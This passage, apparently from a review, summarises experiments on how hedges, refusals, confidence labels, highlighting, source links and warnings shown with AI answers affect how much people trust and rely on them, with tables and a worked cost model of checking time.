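The human experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* compared well-placed hedges with poorly placed ones. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 British adults recorded turns from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out of 24. Participants took the describer's role. After each message from the AI, they said whether they would proceed, ask the AI to change its move, ask it to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Proceeding counted as acceptance. The AI had picked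 the right piece only about 36% of the time.

Five groups of 41 to 43 people saw the same moves with different information:

- The *original* group saw the AI's own message, which was often vague.
- The *description* group also read exactly which piece the AI had picked.
- The *targeted* group saw the description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges.
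- The *self-placed* group saw the description, plus the same hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces.
- The *board* group saw the original message and the board itself.

| Group | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Targeted | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Self-placed | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
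| Board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

Targeted hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board did. Compared with the description alone, they cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). The result was clearer for wrong moves that carried a hedge, where acceptance fell from 59% to 34% (p = 0.014). Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, which suggests that the hedges made people warier of unhedged moves too, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

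Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that was not statistically significant. That is encouraging, but groups of about 42 people are too small to rule out a real drop of five or even ten percentage points.

#### What the misplaced hedges did

Forty-two moves received a hedge based on the model's own estimate, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right. People accepted the 13 right moves 87% of the time with the description alone and 49% of the time with the hedge. This difference is one of the least certain results in the experiment, because it rests on only 13 moves and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test.

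The tested effects were weaker. Across all the right moves, acceptance was 18 points lower with self-placed hedges than with the description alone (p = 0.09). It was 16 points lower on the wrong moves that had a hedge (p = 0.22). On the wrong moves that had none, acceptance was slightly higher, at 62% against 56%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as a good sign.

The experiment shows that self-placed hedges were worse than targeted ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with self-placed hedges than with targeted ones, a significant difference. The experiment doesn't establish that self-placed hedges were worse than no hedges, although the paper concludes that they can do more harm than good.

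The hedges the model placed itself were also close to random. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so randomly placed hedges would have fallen on a wrong move 64% of the time. The model's hedges did so 69% of the time. Its stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.65 over all recorded moves but only 0.5 on the moves in the human study. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 or more, and hedges based on it helped readers in a simulation. The two studies are consistent if the benefit of a hedge depends mainly on how well the signal behind it separates right answers from wrong ones.

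Misplaced hedges would do more damage with a more accurate AI, because they would lead people to decline more right moves. A decision counts as good here if the person accepts a right move or declines a wrong one. With an AI that is right 36% of the time, the description alone leads to about 56% good decisions, and hedges placed by the AI itself lead to 54%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted the same way, the figures would be 71% and 58%.

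#### Saying exactly what the answer is

The precise description expressed no doubt, but it reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% without changing acceptance of right moves or making the AI sound less confident. Participants knew which piece they had asked for, so they could spot a mismatch when the message named the piece.

An assistant can state its assumptions within the answer, for example by telling a traveller "The last weekday train from Central leaves at 23:40". If today is Sunday, or if she is at another station, she can see that the answer doesn't apply. This works only for errors that the user knows enough to recognise. If the timetable is out of date, she can't tell from the sentence. But misunderstood questions are a common source of error, and the models in *Wrong with Confidence* almost never stated their assumptions.

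Participants in the puzzle study judged recorded moves and said what they would do, so their choices had no consequences. In a live exchange, they could have asked a question and got a better answer. This might make a misplaced hedge less harmful, or just more annoying.

### Refusing to answer

An assistant can go further than hedging and give no answer. This prevents the user from accepting a wrong answer, but also from accepting a right one.

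Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says “I Am Unable to Answer”*, asked 599 Americans to rate 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals. Half of the rest were right and half were wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the right answers and the deliberately wrong ones. Some groups saw only a refusal ("I'm unable to answer that question"). Others also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

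In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so they did notice a difference in quality. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec had ranked giving no answer above giving even a hedged wrong one.

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When two of 18 responses were refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on the five-point scale. When four were refusals, a reason raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even two refusals with reasons slightly lowered average satisfaction over the whole session, from 3.38 to 3.21 (p = 0.049). People with a strong need for definite answers judged the refusing systems more harshly overall.

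Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers seem more accurate, since users might infer that it answers only when it has good grounds. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than the answers of an AI that never refused. They were right in this experiment, because the refusals were unrelated to which questions the AI would have got wrong, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. An assistant whose refusals removed its errors might earn more confidence, but its users would need a way to know that the remaining answers were better.

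Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how useful a refusal is. Nobody in the study acted on a wrong answer or suffered the consequences of an error, so the study could not measure the main advantage of refusing. If the assistant in the running example refused to give any of its 40 doubtful answers and the user spent two minutes looking up each one, she would lose as much time as if she had checked them. Compared with accepting every answer, the refusals would save her time if each error wasted ten minutes, but lose her time if each wasted three. If the assistant hedged the same 40 answers instead, she could choose whether to check each one, and she would have an answer to check, which is often quicker than finding one from scratch.

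Refusals, like hedges, can be misplaced. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented facts among the answers it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. Its users would have avoided many errors but had to look up more than half of the answerable questions themselves.

Refusing may be better when an error would be serious and the user is unlikely to check the answer, such as when someone asks whether a wild mushroom is edible. But a developer who trains an assistant on ratings like those in this study would reward it for giving wrong answers rather than refusing. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" already encourage this.

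## Labels, percentages and highlighting shown with an AI answer

A developer can also show a percentage, a label or coloured highlighting with an answer without changing its wording. The idea is older than chatbots. Warren and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that an AI's numerical confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability. Most AI systems studied at the time sorted cases into categories, so each output was one verdict with one probability. A chatbot's answer can contain many claims and reasoning steps, so the developer has to choose whether to mark the whole answer, each step or individual words.

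In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. For health questions, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 77% for legal questions and 59% for everyday ones, such as recipes and trip planning. About four in five said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days.

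### Six displays on one screenshot

A month later, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person studied a screenshot of a single chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high. The answer came with one of six displays:

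- no indicator
- a small label that read "high" or "low" confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, plus a sentence in the answer that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

The researchers gave high and low confidence markings to right and wrong answers alike, so the markings carried no information about accuracy. Among people who saw a marking, answers marked high got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and answers marked low got 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

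Both effects were small. Someone who saw a high marking would rate the answer higher than someone who saw a low one only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Even answers marked low scored above the midpoint of the scale. Anyone who read "30%" as the chance that the answer was right should have thought it more likely wrong than right, but the effect of the marking did not differ significantly between percentages and the other formats.

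These averages compare low markings with high ones rather than with no marking, so they don't show whether high markings raised people's ratings or low ones lowered them. Schneider and colleagues had found that only low labels changed how people intended to use a figure, and the same could be true here.

The format made little difference to initial trust. Trust was slightly higher with labels and source icons than with percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, although most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had preferred percentages. No other differences in initial trust were significant, including when each display was compared with no indicator.

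The evidence that confidence markings work less well for medical answers is weak. Warren and colleagues write that the markings seemed less effective for these answers. People rated medical answers as less accurate overall, but the effect of the markings on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly by topic.

#### After people learned the truth

After the next screen showed whether the answer was right, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by an average of 1.42 for wrong ones, and the differences between displays disappeared. This result matters less for chatbot users who never find out whether an answer was right, because they have only their first impression, which the display can influence.

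Trust in the chatbot fell most after wrong answers marked as high confidence. The simplest explanation is that the marking led people to expect a correct answer. But high markings had also raised initial trust, which left more room for a drop. A larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these people ended up trusting the chatbot less than people who had seen a low marking.

Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, because people mind a confident error more than an unnecessary doubt. But understating confidence can waste users' time. If the assistant in the running example marked its 60 most reliable answers "75% sure" instead of "95% sure", a user with an action threshold of 80% would check all 100 answers. She would lose 200 minutes, compared with 110 with accurate figures.

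The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants did not have to act on the answer, look anything up or choose between accepting it and checking it. Each person saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the markings were informative. The small effects on ratings could be larger or smaller when people have a decision to make.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* measured people's behavior in an experiment with 192 Americans. All had a university education or similar experience, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that answered four of them correctly. Before deciding, participants could open links in the AI's answer or search Google.

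One group saw no confidence indicator. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, with the sensitivity (d') calculated from those rates.

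| What the display marked | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Claims and arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more accepting without clearly making them more discerning. None of the displays significantly changed how strongly agreement depended on whether the AI was right, and none significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. (A table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates, from which the group with marked words has the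 same d' as the group with no display.)

The red marks made people agree more, possibly because a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable. The marks were also a poor guide to errors. Token probabilities depend on wording, so a harmless synonym could be red while a wrong dose stayed unmarked. Some participants said the marks showed them where to look, but others called them "visual noise".

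Highlighting might be more useful if it were based on a better signal than the model's uncertainty about each word. Warren and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI that writes computer code, in which highlighting the parts that programmers would probably need to change helped them finish faster.

The displays for the whole answer and for separate arguments made people less sure of their own final answers. Some of this loss of confidence may have been justified, because people with no display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong. The displays would have been more useful if they had lowered people's confidence mainly in their wrong answers.

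The level of detail can't be isolated as the cause of these effects, because the displays also differed in other ways. The figures for single words came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence ratings that the model generated when prompted. A diagram of arguments also gives people more to read than a bar. The researchers argued that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. The experiment therefore compared three complete designs, and a different diagram or a more accurate bar might have had other effects.

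### How a warning can replace a check

People who saw the diagram of arguments checked the AI's answers less. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often. Yet they did not agree with the AI more often, so they seem to have judged the answer using the diagram instead of links and web searches.

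When a display gives arguments for and against an AI answer, each with a confidence figure, all the figures come from the model that wrote the answer. The display can still look like the result of a check, and readers who have worked through both sides may feel that they have examined the answer. If the model has learned a wrong dose, it may give high figures for both the dose and the arguments supporting it, and readers could find the error only by consulting an outside source.

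Checking less often is an improvement if people skip the checks they don't need. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group with no display searched on about 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. People with the diagram therefore seem to have searched less mainly when the AI was right, although their final accuracy did not improve. The researchers reported a significant interaction only for the use of links, so the pattern for searching needs confirmation.

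The time saved by replacing checks with a display depends on how accurate the figures are. In the running example, where each error wastes ten minutes, accurate figures save the user 90 minutes compared with checking everything. If the figures are inflated to 99% and 90%, both are above her action threshold of 80%, so she checks nothing and loses 210 minutes, ten more than if she had checked every answer. If each error wasted 20 minutes, her threshold would be 90%, and a user who accepted answers shown at exactly 90% would lose 420 minutes.

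Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate users to verify an answer. They examined verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. Some users verified answers using the AI agent's own explanations, but this check still depends on the system that may have made the error.

Both reactions are plausible, because a bare statement of doubt only gives users a reason to look elsewhere, while a detailed display gives them something to examine on the spot, which may satisfy their wish to check. A developer who wants people to consult an outside source could therefore pair a low confidence figure with a specific instruction, such as "Check this dose in the leaflet".

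### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, recruited 400 Americans and analysed results from 397. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again for a small bonus if they were right. The researchers chose the advice so that half of the advice on the reasoning questions was right.

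One group saw plain advice. Another saw advice that always ended with the same reminder to verify the information. A third group saw words highlighted in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. The fourth group read an argument for the answer that never stated it, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

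The table covers reasoning questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. A positive criterion (c) means people leaned towards rejecting the advice.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

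Highlighting mostly reduced reliance: people followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and right advice 14 points less often. Only the drop for wrong advice was statistically significant, but a non-significant drop of 14 points is poor evidence that highlighting had no effect on following right advice. If both drops are real, people would make more good decisions about following advice with highlighting than without it only if less than about 56% of the advice was right.

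On the reasoning questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it didn't indicate which advice to doubt. It may have prompted people to think harder about all the advice, which would help with questions they could work through themselves.

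The result is fragile, though, because it is based on two questions and had a p-value of 0.04 in a study that tested three treatments on several measures. The disclaimer did not significantly improve appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. A reminder to think harder would also help less with a fact the user cannot work out, such as the time of the last train.

On the bean estimates, highlighting made people less likely to adopt the AI's number in full. The share who fully adopted it fell from 47% to 30% when the advice was better than their own estimate, and from 32% to 23% when it wasn't. The share who moved at least slightly towards the AI's number stayed about the same. A study that counted only complete acceptance would miss partial adjustments, which are often sensible for estimates but impossible for yes-or-no questions.

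Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was. On the reasoning questions, people who saw it gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones. They also spent longer on the advice. Implied answers took longer still. On the bean estimates, they made people less likely to use the advice, whether it was good or bad, probably because some people skipped the final calculation.

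Highlighting the support for an answer, rather than doubts about it, can make people trust the answer too much. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts from a question that each part of an answer relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. Highlights make it easy to see whether an answer cites the question's facts correctly, but not whether its conclusion follows from them.

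The title of a 2026 paper by Ojewale and colleagues, *More is not better*, describes trust calibration as fragile when people see visual cues of uncertainty. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report that the paper covers language models that support personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions.

Benk and Sokol object to all such displays when a decision has no clear right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. A "95% sure" label could have been accurate about the distance without helping the hiker judge the risk. The display experiments described here all used questions with a known answer, so they are weaker evidence about decisions in which the user must first work out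 what matters.

### Flagging only the doubtful answers

Marking only doubtful answers avoids cluttering the screen, but users may then think unmarked answers are more likely to be correct. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with news headlines. In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines.

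The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases were small, but about a third the size of the warning's effect on the headlines that carried it. Among the participants whom the researchers asked, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headlines without a warning.

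The second study used a more conspicuous stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", the rate fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without a stamp.

The warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21%. If both reactions stayed the same size, warnings that covered less than about 32% of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. In practice, the second reaction would probably weaken as warnings became rarer, because people who know that warnings are rare have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

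#### When the inference is justified

Pennycook and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a rational reader should trust unflagged items more. The same reasoning applies to AI answers. Let p be the share of all answers that are right, and let r and w be the shares of right and wrong answers that carry a flag. Then

P(right, given no flag) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

The share of unflagged answers that are right is higher than p, the share for all answers, whenever wrong answers are more likely to be flagged than right ones. In the running example, flagging the 40 doubtful answers would leave 60 unflagged. Of those 60, 95% are right, compared with 79% of all the answers, so a user would be right to trust the unflagged answers more.

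Users may trust unflagged answers too much if they take the absence of a flag as proof that an answer is right. If an assistant that is right 80% of the time flagged its right and wrong answers as often as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged theirs, 82.5% of its unflagged answers would be right, only 2.5 percentage points more than for all its answers.

#### Evidence from AI answers

It is unclear whether labels or highlighting on some AI answers make unflagged ones more credible in this way. The experiments by Bo and colleagues and in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* could not detect this effect because they applied the same kind of display to every answer a person saw. The experiment by Warren and colleagues could not detect it either, because each participant saw only one answer.

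The closest evidence comes from studies of hedges in the text, and it is mixed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges seemed to make people warier of unhedged answers too, but in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, only well-placed hedges had this effect. Doubt about some answers may therefore spread to the others and counteract any gain in their credibility.

In Pennycook's second study, the extra credibility disappeared when a third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. Unstamped headlines then clearly had not been fact-checked, and people became slightly less willing to share them. An AI developer could similarly mark every answer the system had assessed, whether the result was high or low, and label the rest "not assessed".

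Users may like having the whole answer highlighted. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), the most popular of several designs coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual. People who had rated the model as accurate despite its errors trusted it less after seeing the errors highlighted. But the researchers had written the answer and chosen the scores by hand, so the colours were more dependable than a real system's would be.

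Marking answers as high-confidence also carries a risk. A fact-checker stamps a claim "TRUE" after investigating it, whereas a confidence figure of 95% means that one answer in 20 is wrong. In the running example, three of the 60 confident answers would be wrong despite a reassuring mark, and the results from Warren and colleagues suggest that such errors damage trust most. Showing the number instead of a tick or the word "verified" would at least make clear that some of the marked answers are wrong.

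### Confidence displays and source links

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, though it doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be right. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways to verify an answer were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI gave and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. Almost all of the 1,000 respondents said they verified answers at least sometimes, but only 14 said they always did.

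This is weaker evidence against confidence displays than it first appears. The question was about requesting a rating, which takes an extra message and may never occur to most users. People might well glance at a percentage already on the screen. They may also overstate their use of sources, because other research that Warren and colleagues cite found that users often don't click on links.

There is better evidence that source links reduce overreliance than that general warnings do. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that sources and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A source makes it easier to find out whether an answer is right, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

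The cost-loss model shows how much time a faster check could save. Suppose a link to the exact passage cuts a check from two minutes to 30 seconds, and an error wastes ten minutes. The user in the running example could then check all 100 answers in 50 minutes. With a confidence display and two-minute checks, she would lose at least 110 minutes. The link would save her more time than the display, even though it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

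That comparison assumes that the source always reveals the error, but the source can be wrong, and chatbots can misrepresent a real source or link to one that doesn't exist. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had come across fake or broken links. If links revealed only half of the errors, checking every answer would leave her with a total loss of 155 minutes. Links would have to reveal about 71% of errors to do as well as the confidence display with two-minute checks that never fail.

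Links can also reassure people who never open them. Warren and colleagues used screenshots, so participants couldn't open the sources. Participants still initially trusted answers with source icons more than answers with percentages, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator, so the experiment doesn't establish that the icons themselves raised trust. A developer can reduce the risk that people trust sources without checking them by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, which several interviewees preferred because it saved them from searching a whole page.

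A confidence display can help a user decide whether to check an answer, and links can then help her check it. If following links caught half of all errors, the user in the example would lose the least time by following them only for the 40 doubtful answers. She would lose 140 minutes, 15 fewer than if she followed every link, because checking a confident answer would take 30 seconds and save only 15 on average.

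Warren and colleagues found that people who saw sources together with a confidence statement were the most satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer, averaging 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. But Sohn, Hong and Park note that citations can make people trust an answer too much, while stated doubt may make them more cautious, and that little is known about how the two interact. A user who sees "55% sure" beside three respectable sources may follow the links, or may decide that three sources are enough and accept the answer.

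## Warnings about the system as a whole, and learning from its mistakes

How a user responds to "55% sure" beside three links may depend on what she already believes about the assistant. She may trust the links and ignore the figure if she believes that it looks up every fact before answering, but she has more reason to open the links if she knows that it can misrepresent a source. A developer can try to change such beliefs with a general warning or a summary of the assistant's record. The user may also change them herself when answers turn out to be wrong.

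### Starting from what people believe

Psychologists call this kind of working picture a mental model. According to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, it consists of the concepts a person uses to understand a hazardous process and draw conclusions about it. In *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues used this idea as the basis of a method for designing messages about hazards. Earlier designers had assumed that their audience knew nothing beforehand and needed only estimates of the risk. People have little time for such messages, so designers have to choose which facts to include.

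*New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes the method in three steps. Designers first consult the research to establish what people need to know to decide well. They then use interviews and surveys to learn how people decide and where they go wrong. Finally, they draft a message and test it on the intended audience. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes the aim as bringing people's understanding closer to that of experts by correcting misunderstandings and supplying missing information.

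The designers of an assistant that answers questions about trains might find that the main danger is an out-of-date timetable. Interviews might then show that users know the assistant makes mistakes but assume it has checked today's timetable. The warning "I haven't opened today's timetable" would correct that assumption, while "AI can make mistakes" would only repeat what these users already know.

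In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) reviewed twenty years of risk communication and called most of its mistakes natural, even intelligent, so newcomers might be tempted to repeat them. AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of telling people about a risk and assuming they will know what to do about it.

### Conveying a threat and conveying a response

A warning can describe a threat ("Chatbots sometimes invent drug doses") or a way to respond to it ("Compare any dose with the leaflet"). In the Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of how people react to frightening messages, people judge separately how serious a threat is and whether they can do anything about it. If the threat seems serious and they see no effective response, they tend to avoid the subject instead of dealing with the danger. With a chatbot, avoidance would mean relying on it less.

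In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that fear-based messages generally worked, but worked better when they also helped people respond. Zhou and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on health questions with 500 American adults to test whether the same is true of warnings about chatbots.

One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chat, much like the disclaimers in current products. The other four groups first read cards that each named a risk, showed an example of it in a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The risks were either general or specific to health, and two of these groups also read how language models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness,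 and answered questions about trust.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Trust in chatbots for health information | Confidence in deciding when to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Cards instead of the disclaimer alone | −0.45 | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| Health risks instead of general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Cards with an explanation of how models work | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) |

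*n.s. = not statistically significant*

People who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the disclaimer group trusted chatbots more than the average card reader did. The researchers had expected the cards to make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot, but that rating hardly differed between the groups (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without).

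A confidence rating that stays flat is not clearly a failure, because people can be confident in a bad decision. In the disclaimer group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards narrowed the differences in both trust and certainty between people who knew little and people who knew more. Only people who knew more became more confident in their decisions, and people who disliked effortful thinking became less confident.

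Zhou and colleagues interpret the narrower gap in trust as a correction of overtrust. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much trust the chatbots deserved, and the views of better-informed participants are only a rough substitute. Their knowledge test also had only two questions. These results come from at least ten exploratory comparisons, and only the link between knowledge and decision confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for that many.

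The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants never had to accept an answer, check it or tell a right one from a wrong one. Lower trust could therefore have made reliance better calibrated or reduced it across the board. The closest measure was how comfortable people felt using a chatbot instead of a search engine for five kinds of task. The cards lowered the preference for chatbots by about 0.3 standard deviations for medical questions and for help with impairments, and had no detectable effect for companionship. This could reflect selective caution, but the estimates are imprecise and the researchers did not test whether the effect differed between tasks.

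Participants' written comments suggest why the cards did not make them surer. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how. The cards described threats and their causes but, as far as the researchers report, did not recommend specific checks. Some people also drew the wrong lesson. One thought an example about privacy meant that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records.

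Designers who followed the mental models approach would probably have caught that misreading in testing. The wording on the cards came largely unchanged from two lists of risks that researchers had compiled for other experts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may have been hard for lay readers. The experiment is therefore a weak test of warnings that start from what users believe, though it tests detailed warnings well.

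### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A warning that errors happen doesn't reveal how often. Suppose the developer in the running example tells the user that 79% of the assistant's answers are right. That figure can help her choose one policy for all the answers, such as checking every one when errors would have serious consequences, but it doesn't help her tell which ones to doubt.

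*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall accuracy with more specific information. Each of the 272 American participants saw a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more for a bonus, and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

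One group worked alone and another saw only the AI's prediction. The other three saw the prediction along with either a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy "for similar individuals". To calculate this last figure, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes. It sorted the people being judged into categories by their characteristics, and the display gave the share of each category that the AI had judged correctly, such as 82.5%.

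The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with a figure below 80%, which gave people a reason for doubt, and the other four came with a misleadingly high figure. The table shows how the odds of following the AI changed compared with seeing only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, which would turn a 50% chance of following the AI into 67%.

| Information beside the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure | Final answers right |
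|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (n.s.) | 1.3 (n.s.) | 79.6% |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 81.5% |

People who worked alone got 78.0% right. The groups that saw confidence or accuracy on similar cases did significantly better, but the group that saw overall accuracy did not. The gains were less than two answers in 40. The study compared these groups with people working alone, not with people who saw only the prediction. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 2.5-percentage-point advantage of similar-case accuracy over the prediction alone could be due to chance.

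*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two other co-authors, 2026), an article for clinicians, describes a 272-person study that appears to be the same one. The article recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The earlier figures support a weaker claim. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was high, seeing either its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases made people more likely to follow it. Accuracy on similar cases had a smaller effect than confidence, but the difference was not significant.

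The experiment also could not show which kind of figure is better for identifying errors. The researchers had selected cases in which both figures fell on the same side of 80%, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting much the same signal. Still, a past record such as "right in 7 of 10 questions about train times" has an advantage, because it makes clear what the figure means.

A developer needs enough past cases to calculate such a record. If the assistant has answered four questions about a small railway and got them all right, the raw record is 100%, which is far too reassuring. One remedy is to add imaginary cases that match the overall accuracy:

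adjusted accuracy = (k + m × a)/(n + m)

Here n is the number of similar answers, k is the number of those that were right, a is the overall accuracy and m is the number of imaginary cases. With an overall accuracy of 80% and ten imaginary cases, the record of four out of four becomes (4 + 8)/14, or 86%, while a record of 400 out of 400 becomes 99.5%. *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) compared a raw local measure with a smoothed one on medical images, and used gaps between them to identify cases where the local evidence was thin or misleading.

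Participants who saw case-by-case information made better decisions but did not report a better understanding of the AI. Wang suggests that people therefore learn how much to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. But all participants learned the right answer after every case, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of practice.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

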